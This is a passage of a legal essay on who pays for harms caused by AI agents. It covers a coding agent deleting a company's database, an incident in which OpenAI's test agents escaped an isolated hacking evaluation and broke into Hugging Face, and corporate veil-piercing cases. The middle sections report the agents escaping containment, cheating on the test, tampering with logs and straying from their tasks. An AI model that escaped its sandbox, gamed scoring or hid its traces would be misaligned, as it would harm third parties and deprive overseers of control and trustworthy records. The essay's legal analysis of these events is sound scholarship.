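Herbosch argues that AI calls for targeted changes to tort law rather than an overhaul. He compares the difficulty of tracing harm to an AI system with medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether different treatment would have saved the patient. The PocketOS incident supports him on causation, because nobody doubts which request deleted the data. Herbosch finds AI's distinctive problems mainly in highly complex systems and in systems whose benefits go largely to people other than those who would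 pay for the harm.

One of Herbosch's proposals would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, making developers liable however careful they were. PocketOS would then not have to describe a safer design for Anthropic's model, though it would need evidence about the model's training, which Anthropic holds. But the proposal would leave the rule on pure economic loss in place. Herbosch himself complains that studies of particular uses, such as self-driving cars, deal mainly with physical harm, which arises in only a small fraction of AI applications. The rule on pure economic loss also limits claims against deployers, so even if PocketOS was careless with its token, the rental firms would still have to rely mainly on their contracts with it.

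### What the terms of service leave

Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, anyone who lets its agents run code without asking is "assuming all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code", including data loss. PocketOS had presumably enabled this feature, since nobody approved the deletion. The terms also limit Cursor's total liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous six months. Cursor may have changed the wording since April, but it already made users bear the risks of AI suggestions in June 2025, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025).

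Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) limits liability to "the total amounts paid to Railway under this Agreement" in the previous twelve months. It also tells customers to make their own backups. PocketOS may instead have been subject to Railway's *Terms of Service* for ordinary customers, which also cap damages.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* similarly limit its liability to companies that buy its models directly, to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". PocketOS reached the model through Cursor, so it probably had no contract with Anthropic for this work. Without a contract, the cap would not apply, but PocketOS would have to sue in tort, where the rule on pure economic loss would probably defeat its claim.

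Suppose a firm in PocketOS's position never gets its data back and loses $200,000. It pays Cursor $200 a month and Railway $2,000 a month, the committed spending that Railway's support pages mention for enterprise teams.

| Company | Limit | Calculation | Most the firm could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Six months' fees or $100 | 6 × $200 | $1,200 |
| Railway | Twelve months' payments | 12 × $2,000 | $24,000 |
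| Anthropic | No contract with the firm | None | Probably nothing |

The total is $25,200, so the firm would bear at least $174,800 (about 87%) of the loss, and probably all of it. Railway's agreement excludes liability for lost data, data recovery and lost business, whatever the customer has paid. Cursor's terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, in addition to the clause on automatic execution.

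Railway's liability limits do not apply to gross negligence, which California courts describe as an extreme departure from ordinary care. The firm would point out that Railway had a safeguard on its dashboard but left it off the API. Railway would reply that it kept off-site backups for emergencies. A court would probably find ordinary negligence at worst. The firm might also argue that Cursor's marketing misled it, since Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that "can stop" commands destructive to live systems. But "can stop" does not mean the guardrails will stop every such command, and Cursor's terms disclaim all warranties.

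A sensible argument for these caps is that a cloud host does not know whether a customer's database is worth $5,000 or $5 million, while the customer does and can buy a backup for $20 a month. If the host were fully liable, it would have to charge everyone more to cover the few customers with very valuable data. This argument is less convincing when the fault is in the host's own API, which customers cannot inspect or repair.

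A liability cap also gives a wealthy company some of the protection that a shell company gives its owners. Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, so it is unlikely to be short of money, but PocketOS could still collect no more than $1,200 from it. Cursor's terms forbid class actions, so customers with the same complaint would each have to sue separately. Crane's post seems to have made Railway change its API so quickly, and a customer whose complaint attracts less attention can't count on the same response.

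### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software whether customers install it or use it over the internet. If a component is defective, its maker and the maker of the whole product are both liable, and neither can exclude this liability by contract. The AI model inside an agent could be such a component. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

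None of this would help PocketOS, because companies cannot claim. The directive also excludes claims for the destruction of data used even partly for professional purposes. Crane's list of earlier accidents includes a Cursor user who lost a dissertation. A European student in that position could probably claim the cost of restoring it if the agent was defective, but would have little to claim if a free backup existed. A professor could not claim for the accident described in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, because a syllabus and a year of lecture notes are professional data.

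The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims under national law easier to prove, including for businesses. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. PocketOS would have gained little from it, since proving the cause was not its main difficulty and each country would still have decided which losses to compensate. German law generally refuses negligence claims for pure economic loss and French law does not, so a rental firm in Lyon would have had a better chance than one in Munich, with or without the directive.

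### The AI LEAD Act

A US Senate bill would go further for businesses. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would make AI developers liable to businesses as well as consumers for defective design, failure to warn and broken express warranties. Senators Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed it. Its definition of a developer is broad enough to include Cursor and Anthropic, so PocketOS would no longer have to argue whether software is a product. It would still have to show that its lost data and income count as harm under the Act.

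The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by an AI system. A $1,200 cap on a $200,000 loss would be an obvious term to challenge. Cursor could reply that the cap is reasonable because the customer could have protected itself with a cheap backup, and courts would have to decide how much that matters. The bill would apply to any lawsuit begun after it became law, even over earlier harm, and claimants would have four years from discovering the harm and its cause. PocketOS could therefore sue under it over the April deletion if Congress passed it in time.

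The bill places much less liability on deployers. PocketOS would be liable as a developer only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. If the rental firms sued Cursor and PocketOS together under the Act, the court would have to dismiss PocketOS from the case as long as Cursor was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. Yet PocketOS could have prevented the loss for a few dollars a month. State negligence law would still give it some reason to take care, because the Act overrides state law only where the two conflict. Railway might also avoid liability under the Act by arguing that a hosting service is not an AI system, although the bill's definition is broad enough to make that uncertain.

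If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer must pay whatever the developer would have owed, and can try to recover the money from the developer afterwards. This gives a business a reason to check whether the company selling it an agent could pay for an accident. Shifting the debt to the deployer does not help the victim if the deployer has no money either.

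## AI agents that broke into another company: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Unlike PocketOS, which had chosen its coding agent and accepted the vendor's terms, Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests. Its case is simpler in one way, because OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and set their tasks, which made it developer, deployer and principal at once. It is uncertain which rule, if any, would make OpenAI pay.

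The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. The agents got out and looked for the test's answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a research group that investigated the incident, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files and about 700 of them had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI called the incident evidence that agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

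### Claims and investigations so far

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued, and no settlement is publicly known. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that neither demand is a lawsuit.

On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), asked a California court to forbid OpenAI from accessing computers without authorization, including through its agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group does not seek damages and that OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants obtain court orders and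 the return of money but not damages. LASST says the attack forced it to divert staff and money. That may let it sue, because California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

State attorneys general have more power to investigate. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued one in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and misled people about its safety practices. He says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit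 seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Bonta wants two OpenAI entities to each pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 700 attacking agents, the two would owe $3.5 million in total, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could arrive at a very different number of violations for the alleged deception of the public, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. Penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover its costs.

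### When an employer pays for an employee's wrong

If 700 OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face to copy the answers to a test, Hugging Face would probably rely on respondeat superior. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) breaks the rule into steps that a claimant must prove:

1. There was an agent, meaning a person who agreed to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control.
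2. The agent was an employee, because the employer controlled how the work was done or had the right to control it.
3. The employee committed a tort.
4. The employee did so within the scope of employment, either while doing assigned work or in a course of conduct that was subject to the employer's control.

The employer's own carelessness is not on the list, and even an employer who forbade the conduct can be liable.

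Most disputes are about the fourth step. An English judge held in 1834 that a master is not liable when his servant is "on a frolic of his own", and courts have since distinguished a frolic from a detour. If a delivery driver leaves her route to buy a coffee and hits a cyclist, she is on a detour and her employer is liable. If she hits the cyclist while driving the van to another city to visit a friend, she is on a frolic and her employer usually isn't liable. Under the *Restatement*, conduct is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of action that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

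*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) extended the employer's liability further. A Coast Guard ship was under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn when one of its sailors came back drunk from shore leave. For no clear reason, he turned some wheels on the dock wall, which opened valves that let in water. The ship slid off its blocks, and part of the dock sank. The government argued, correctly, that the sailor had not been serving any purpose of the Coast Guard.

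Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable anyway. He thought an enterprise should answer for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities", and a crew living aboard a ship in drydock will cross the dock at all hours, sometimes drunk. Liability did not require anyone to foresee that a sailor would turn those particular wheels. Friendly said the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because any of its customers might have done that.

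### OpenAI's agents at each step

The claim fails at the first step because a computer program cannot be an agent under the *Restatement*, as Seng and Tan pointed out.

The second step would be easy to meet if the first were met. OpenAI chose how to train the models, wrote the tasks, ran everything on computers it controlled and could shut the agents down. No employer has that much control over its staff. OpenAI could reply that the agents had evaded its controls, but the test is the right to control, which an employer keeps even when an employee is secretly disobeying.

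The third step also fails, because software cannot commit a tort for which OpenAI would be liable. Even if a court overlooked that, many of the torts that fit a break-in require a particular state of mind. Trespass to goods, for instance, generally requires intentional interference.

The agents' conduct probably falls within the scope of the work. OpenAI had asked them to solve hacking problems, and they broke into Hugging Face to get credit for solving them. An employee who uses a forbidden method to do an assigned job is usually still within the scope of employment, as when a repossession agent breaks into a locked garage to get the car. Some agents strayed further from the assigned work, however. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the group. OpenAI also found that many agents kept attacking after they had the right answers, because they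 wrongly believed that the answers alone would not earn credit. Their continued attacks look like a mistaken effort to do the job, so a court would probably call them a detour within the scope of the work.

The question is even easier under Friendly's test. When a company builds agents to be good at hacking, turns down their safeguards and runs hundreds of them on hacking problems, a break-in at another company is an accident highly characteristic of that activity.

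The usual reasons for the rule still apply to OpenAI. It benefits from the tests, can spread the cost of accidents over its business and is better placed than any outsider to prevent an escape. Prevention is arguably a stronger reason here than with human staff, because the threat of prison or financial loss helps to deter an employee from breaking into a building but does not directly deter an AI agent. Nearly all the pressure to prevent another break-in therefore has to fall on the company.

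Friendly was sceptical of the argument from prevention, noting that drydock owners might put locks on their valves if they had to bear such losses. Hugging Face could also have had stronger security, since the agents exploited weaknesses in its systems. But an outsider can only guard against attacks in general, whereas OpenAI knew it was running this test and when.

### Whose intent counts under the hacking laws

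The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), under which Amazon sued Perplexity, fits Hugging Face's kind of loss better than ordinary negligence law does. A victim can sue for the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring its systems. But the intruder must have accessed the computer intentionally.

The Ninth Circuit's August ruling in the Amazon case makes it easier to establish who accessed the computers, which is half of this claim. The court treated the shopper as the one who gained access because the assistant was a tool running on the shopper's own machine. In July the agents ran on OpenAI's systems, at its expense and on its tasks, with no customer involved, so if anyone accessed Hugging Face's computers, it was OpenAI.

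Treating the agents as tools also makes intent harder to prove, because the intent would have to be that of OpenAI's staff, and no evidence has emerged that any of them wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws in some cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

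LASST tries to get around this in two ways. Its complaint relies on California's anti-hacking statute, which requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered without permission, and that OpenAI's people caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The first allegation assumes that software can know things, which no American court has clearly accepted. The second is more conventional. People are willfully blind when they suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it.

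OpenAI's report partly supports the second allegation. In late May, more than a month before the attack, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. Courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, even if, as OpenAI says here, the people handling the later security response did not learn of its significance. But knowing that an agent had reached the internet is not the same as knowing that agents would break into another business. In *Quoine*, B2C2 won partly because its programmer did not know, when he wrote the software, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price. A court equally strict about what OpenAI's staff knew would probably reject this part of the claim.

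The wording also affects the order that LASST wants, which would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the July attack while it was happening, that order might not have prohibited it. The request to bar unfair business practices is broader and may be more useful.

LASST also cites AB 316, California's bar on the autonomy defence. But if the claimant must prove that a person knew what was happening and cannot, OpenAI does not need that defence.

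Bonta's nuisance claim depends less on anyone's intent to hack. He alleges that OpenAI wrongly chose to develop and test dangerous models without adequate safeguards. When California courts held paint companies liable in nuisance for promoting lead paint for use in homes, they required proof that the companies knew about the hazard, but not that they intended harm. OpenAI would dispute that its tests interfered with a public right, since the July attack harmed one company and its customers. That is partly why Bonta's other examples matter. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several, including incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation and the loss of data from Australian government websites.

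### Standards for software that intends nothing

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the premise that AI programs have no intentions and argue that the law should judge them by objective standards instead. A court would compare what the program did with what a reasonable person would have done, or treat the program as though it intended the ordinary consequences of its actions. The people and companies that design and deploy it would be responsible for meeting the standard.

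Their main reason is that nobody should be able to reduce their duties by replacing a human worker with software. If a human tester employed by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have to compensate Hugging Face. There seems to be little reason to reduce that compensation because the tester was a program, particularly when the program can be copied 700 times.

This works well for compensation and less well for punishment. Making a company pay for a break-in as though someone had intended it only moves the loss from the victim to the business that created the risk. Convicting the company or its staff of a crime that requires intent is much harder to justify when nobody intended the break-in. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so a court that relaxed its intent requirement for a civil claim would also relax it for prosecutors. The Ninth Circuit was worried about this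 when it declined to read the act broadly against Perplexity.

The scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose "functional intent", which would keep intent in the law but look for it in how a system behaves. A court might ask whether the system pursued a result, changed its approach when blocked, and carried on despite signs that the conduct was forbidden. It could do this without deciding whether the system has a mind.

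OpenAI's agents would probably satisfy such a test. They persisted for days and found new routes when OpenAI closed old ones. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but reasoned that it might still achieve the goal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents worked together for days to get their cheating past the scoring system and tried to tamper with logs. The agents' pattern of conduct is better evidence than their written reasoning, but here both support the same conclusion.

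Still, finding functional intent in the software would not by itself make OpenAI liable. Another rule would have to attribute that intent to the company, and respondeat superior cannot do so as long as software is not a legal person. Functional intent therefore solves the problem with the third step of the doctrine but not the first. Judges could also disagree about how much goal-seeking is enough, since even a thermostat pursues a result and adjusts when the room cools.

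Writers on "agentic torts" have considered how existing rules might treat autonomous drift, in which an agent moves away from the task it was given. The obvious comparison is with the doctrine of frolic and detour. An agent that looks up a hint on a public website during a closed test is on a detour, while one that drops its own task and spends days gaining access to computers for other agents to use is closer to a frolic.

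I think most victims would say that borrowing the distinction would be a mistake, and they would have a good argument. When a human employee goes on a frolic, liability moves from the employer to the employee, who can at least be sued, but if an AI agent did the same, nobody would be liable. The further an agent strayed from its instructions, the less its company would owe, even though companies most need a reason to control the agents that stray furthest. Friendly's test avoids this problem because it depends on the risks of the enterprise rather than on what the worker was trying to achieve. In California, AB 316 would probably also bar a company from pleading that its agent was on a frolic, since that is close to pleading that the AI acted autonomously.

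### A tool and a careless user

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, takes the simpler view that AI is a tool and that the people behind it remain responsible. This view avoids all four steps, because nobody has to decide whether software can be an employee or act outside the scope of its employment. It also means a company cannot escape responsibility by arguing that its product acted independently.

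The tool view is usually enough to decide who is bound by a contract, as with the hotel's lamps. In a tort case it identifies the defendant, but the claimant must usually also show that the defendant was at fault, so a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would normally owe nothing.

OpenAI would have some difficulty showing that it did. According to its report, after agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, the company opened a security incident, rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests. It had also set the agents problems that may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. A claimant would argue that giving persistent agents an impossible problem and reduced safeguards encourages them to cheat, especially since OpenAI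 found that a training run had rewarded similar behaviour.

In OpenAI's defence, it had isolated the test, and the agents escaped by using flaws that neither it nor the software's maker knew about. It had also fixed what it understood to be wrong in early July. A jury would have to decide whether a careful lab would have understood more. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's report describes an internal alert on 19 July, after which it made the connection and notified Hugging Face. On either account the monitoring was slow, because the intrusion was over by then.

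Hugging Face's costs were presumably mostly staff time and security repairs. If a court treats those as purely economic loss, it may refuse a negligence claim even when the case for carelessness is strong. The CFAA covers such costs but requires intent, and it bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its property, but it would again have to prove an intentional act.

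However, Ohm told the senators that state tort law could adapt and that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could be used to hold AI companies to account. The FTC, which enforces that ban, can find a practice unfair without proving intent. It must show that the practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. But the FTC mostly obtains orders about future conduct, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its main way of getting money back for victims through the courts.

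Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more worried. In his view, an agent might behave in a way that would make a person a criminal, while existing law held nobody responsible for it (reported in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, which relays a Bloomberg report). He is right that this can happen, if the developer and deployer are both careful and the agent does something harmful anyway. The July attack is not a clear example, because a court could well find that OpenAI was careless. But as labs improve their safeguards, a larger share of the remaining accidents will be the kind Weil describes, and under a negligence rule the victims will bear the losses.

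### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap in the hacking law, the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend it to cover companies that build or operate AI agents, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

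| Proposal | Who is liable | Standard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy, developers | A developer that knew or should have known its agent could hack | Failure to put reasonable safeguards in place | Hacking |
| Hawley–Murphy, operators | The business or person running the agent | Knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss | Hacking |
| CLAIM Act draft | The developer | Liable even if it took reasonable care | Harm to third parties |

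The first row would make the most difference to a company in Hugging Face's position. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and nobody would have to prove that an employee intended the break-in. If the bill keeps the CFAA's definition of loss, cleanup costs would count too, so the rule on pure economic loss would not prevent the company from recovering them. The bill would not help the strawberry retailer or the traveller with the $900 ticket, because their agents did not hack anybody.

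The operator standard is much harder to meet. A business that bought a reputable agent without knowing it might attack anyone would not be liable, which seems fair in most cases. But the standard also gives operators some reason not to learn too much about their agents, a problem that also arose with the trading firm that watched its software only during office hours.

The bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general act against developers and operators, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison is the part most open to criticism, because a developer that merely "should have known" and whose safeguards fell short has been negligent, and American law seldom imprisons people for negligence. Hawley described a higher standard when he announced his plans. Roll Call reported that AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for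 reckless deployment, and recklessness means ignoring a known risk. The choice between negligence and recklessness could decide many cases, including one like OpenAI's, where some staff had seen a warning sign and others had not understood it.

There is also the practical objection that nearly every developer would meet the knowledge requirement, because almost any capable model can now do some hacking. Liability would then depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, and there is no settled standard for that. The uncertainty is worst for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because users can remove the safeguards after release. A court could consider only whether the safeguards were reasonable at release, but some developers might stop publishing their models rather than rely on courts to do so.

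Reports conflict on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) mentions only plans to introduce it. Hawley's release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" it. Neither the bill nor the CLAIM Act appears to have passed either chamber. Even if the Hawley–Murphy bill became law, the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would prevent prosecutors from using its new offences against OpenAI for the July attack.

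Many Republicans oppose new rules of this sort because they fear falling behind China. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst made this argument at the September hearing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new regulation. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". That overstates their liability under current law, which often requires carelessness or intent, but as a proposal it is close to Trahan's draft.

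The CLAIM Act would address the problem Weil raised, because even a careful developer would have to pay. How much it would help businesses depends on whether "harm" includes pure economic loss. If it does not, a company that spends a month securing its servers might still recover nothing. According to LaCasse, Ohm proposed a narrower form of strict liability, which would apply to developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. He also proposed separately amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue over cyberattacks by AI agents. Nobody was hurt in July, so Ohm's strict liability proposal would not help Hugging Face.

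OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it cannot object, as a developer fairly may in other cases, to paying for the mistakes of thousands of customers when it cannot see how they configure its agents. It has a better argument that strict liability would penalize testing. OpenAI ran these tests to find out how dangerous its models were and what safeguards they needed, and a lab that had to pay for every escape might test less. But the lab would also be strictly liable for what the model did after release, when many more people would be using it, so skipping the tests would probably cost it more. The argument is stronger against a rule that imposed strict liability only for accidents in testing and left released products to ordinary negligence law.

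## A taxi fleet split into small companies: Walkovszky v Carlton

OpenAI can afford to pay for the break-in at Hugging Face if a court orders it to. But even strict liability gets a victim little from a company with no money, and people were organising businesses around that fact long before AI agents existed. In the best-known American case, decided in 1966, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, had to decide whether a badly injured pedestrian could collect from the people who had divided a fleet of taxis among ten companies with almost no assets.

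### Ten companies and twenty cabs

In 1962 a taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. The cab belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, which owned one other cab and carried $10,000 of insurance on each, the legal minimum. *Corporations—Stockholders' Personal Liability*, a law review note on the case, adds that both cabs were heavily mortgaged. The medallions, the city licences to operate the cabs, were valuable, but creditors apparently could not seize them.

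William Carlton and two others had organised Seon and nine similar cab companies and were their main stockholders. Walkovszky sued the driver, the ten cab companies, two other companies and three individuals, according to the New York Appellate Division's *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1965). He alleged that the companies were really one business because they shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garage, and that splitting it up was a fraud on the public.

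Carlton asked for the claim against him to be dismissed before trial, so the judges had to assume that the alleged facts were true and decide whether they would justify liability. They held, by five votes to two, that the facts would not. Fuld (1966) wrote for the majority in *Walkovsky v Carlton* that people may form a company specifically to escape personal liability. An owner loses that protection by using control of the company to further their own business instead of the company's. The company is then in effect the owner's agent, and the owner is liable under respondeat superior. Walkovszky had alleged that the companies' assets were intermingled, but he had given no details of Carlton moving personal money in and out of the companies as it suited him.

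Thin capital alone did not make an owner personally liable. Thousands of New York drivers owned a single cab through a company and carried the minimum insurance, and Fuld pointed out that a rule based on a company's lack of assets would make all of them personally liable too. If the $10,000 minimum was too low, he wrote, the legislature should raise it. He also rejected the fraud argument, because a pedestrian's injuries are the same whether the cab belongs to a one-cab company or to a fleet.

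That is true of the injuries but not of the owners' position. A driver with one cab probably puts most of his business at risk each time he goes out, while the owners of a fleet split into ten companies risk a tenth of theirs.

### The dissent and the second complaint

Judge Keating, dissenting, would have held all the shareholders liable. He thought they had deliberately given the companies too little capital and then drained the income, knowing that a large fleet on the streets 24 hours a day was bound to hurt people. In his view, the legislature had set the insurance minimum so that victims would get something from drivers who had nothing, not to shelter owners who could have used their profits to buy more insurance.

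His rule applied only to shareholders who took part in running a company that served the public, and only if its capital could not meet liabilities that were certain to arise. He would have spared owners whose company could not afford more insurance, or had started with enough money and lost it. These limits largely resolve the majority's worry about drivers with one cab, though courts would have to examine what each company earned and what extra insurance would have cost.

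Keating also relied on a 1944 case in which the US Supreme Court made the shareholders of a holding company pay under a banking statute, although they had set the company up in good faith. The court refused to let the holding company defeat the statute's policy. The same reasoning could matter if a legislature requires businesses to insure their AI agents and some businesses move their agents into shell companies to avoid the requirement.

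The majority had left Walkovszky free to file a new complaint, and he did. In the New York Appellate Division's *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), four of the five judges accepted it because it now alleged that Carlton and the others were running the fleet in their individual capacities. The fifth, Judge Rabin, objected that Walkovszky had added conclusions without facts to support them. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968), all seven judges agreed that the complaint was now sufficient and left Walkovszky to prove his allegations at trial. No verdict appears to have been published. Carlton was still a defendant after years of litigation, although lawyers remember the case as a victory for owners.

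### What courts look for now

Most states use a two-part test. Traynor (1961), in *Minton v. Cavaney*, gives the Californian version. The company and its owner must have such a "unity of interest and ownership" that they no longer have separate personalities, and it must be inequitable to treat the debt as the company's alone. New York's highest court restated its test in 1993, requiring that the owner completely dominated the company in the transaction and used that power to commit a fraud or wrong against the claimant. The claimant must prove both parts. An unpaid judgment is generally not enough to satisfy the second, or the owners of every failed company would be liable.

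Judges apply this test using lists of factors, none of which has a fixed weight. *Kinney Shoe Corporation v. Lincoln M. Polan* (Chapman, 1991) reproduces a West Virginia list of nineteen. They include mixing the company's money with the owner's, failing to keep minutes, having too little capital for the risks of the business, sharing offices and employees, hiding who is behind the company, and moving assets into one company while leaving the debts in another.

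Some courts have given a company's lack of capital more weight than New York did. In *Minton*, a girl drowned in a public swimming pool run by Seminole, a company with no substantial assets. Her parents won $10,000 from Seminole, could not collect it, and sued Cavaney, the company's lawyer, who had also been a director and its treasurer. Traynor wrote that owners are personally liable when they "provide inadequate capitalization and actively participate in the conduct of corporate affairs". He rejected the argument that this rule applied only to contract debts. But the court reversed the parents' judgment against Cavaney's estate because he had not been a party to the first lawsuit, so the estate was entitled to contest whether Seminole had been negligent and how much the parents were owed.

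In *Kinney Shoe*, Lincoln Polan formed two companies. The first leased a factory building from Kinney, and the second took part of the building and agreed to pay half the rent. The first company had no money, bank account or officers. Polan paid the first month's rent himself, and nobody paid any after that. Kinney won a $166,400 judgment against the first company and then sued Polan, who had to pay. Chapman summed up the reason as "nothing in, nothing out, no protection", meaning that the company did not shield Polan from its debts because he had put no capital into it.

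Both cases involved more than missing capital. Seminole never issued any shares, and Polan kept no minutes and held no meetings. A shell company run by AI would probably have better records, since software can write minutes, keep separate accounts and file annual forms for very little money. The West Virginia judges considered these formalities a small burden in return for limited liability. As that burden shrinks towards nothing, a full set of minutes becomes poor evidence that the owners have treated the company as a real business, and it was never evidence that the company could pay for an accident.

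*Minton* is worse for the people who sign the forms. Cavaney had said that he was only a temporary director, as a favour to his client. Traynor replied that a director cannot give up the duties of the office in that way. He also inferred that Cavaney was an owner from a plan to issue him a third of the shares. A court could give the same reply to someone who owns part of a company, signs as its director and leaves every decision to software. Two of the judges added that a lawyer who merely forms a company for a client should not be liable for its debts.

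An owner can also choose a state with a more favourable rule, because courts often apply the law of the state where the company was formed. In Texas, a statute passed in 1989 protects owners from the company's contract debts unless they used the company to commit actual fraud, mainly for their own direct benefit. It also stops contract creditors from relying on the company's failure to follow corporate formalities. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard* describes a case in which an eyewear seller agreed to sell 49% of itself to a special-purpose company in a $29 million deal but never received the money. The judge dismissed the attempt to pierce the veil but let a fraud claim proceed.

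### Reaching the sister companies

Walkovszky had mixed together two claims that would make different parties liable. If Carlton was using the companies to carry on a personal business, he would be liable himself. If the ten companies were fragments of one larger business, all ten would be liable together, but Carlton would not be personally liable. Fuld thought the facts Walkovszky alleged might support the second claim, usually called enterprise liability, but not the first.

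He contrasted the case with *Mangan*, an earlier New York case in which four companies owned the cabs and an affiliate, Terminal, did nearly everything else, including servicing, inspecting and dispatching them. The cabs had Terminal's name on their sides. Terminal owned no shares in the four companies, but the court held it liable because they were merely its instruments for running a taxi business.

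Enterprise liability can greatly increase the assets available to a victim when the fleet is large. The New York Supreme Court's *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958) describes a fleet whose owners had divided it among 150 companies with identical officers. The defendants' claim handlers said they could offer no more than $3,500, because the company had only a $5,000 bond and two taxis worth $2,300 each. If the other companies owned the same, the fleet's taxis were worth $690,000 in total.

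The objection is that other people may have relied on the companies being separate. A garage that gave credit to one company after checking that it had no debts would have to share the value of that company's two cabs with someone injured by another company's cab.

### How often courts pierce

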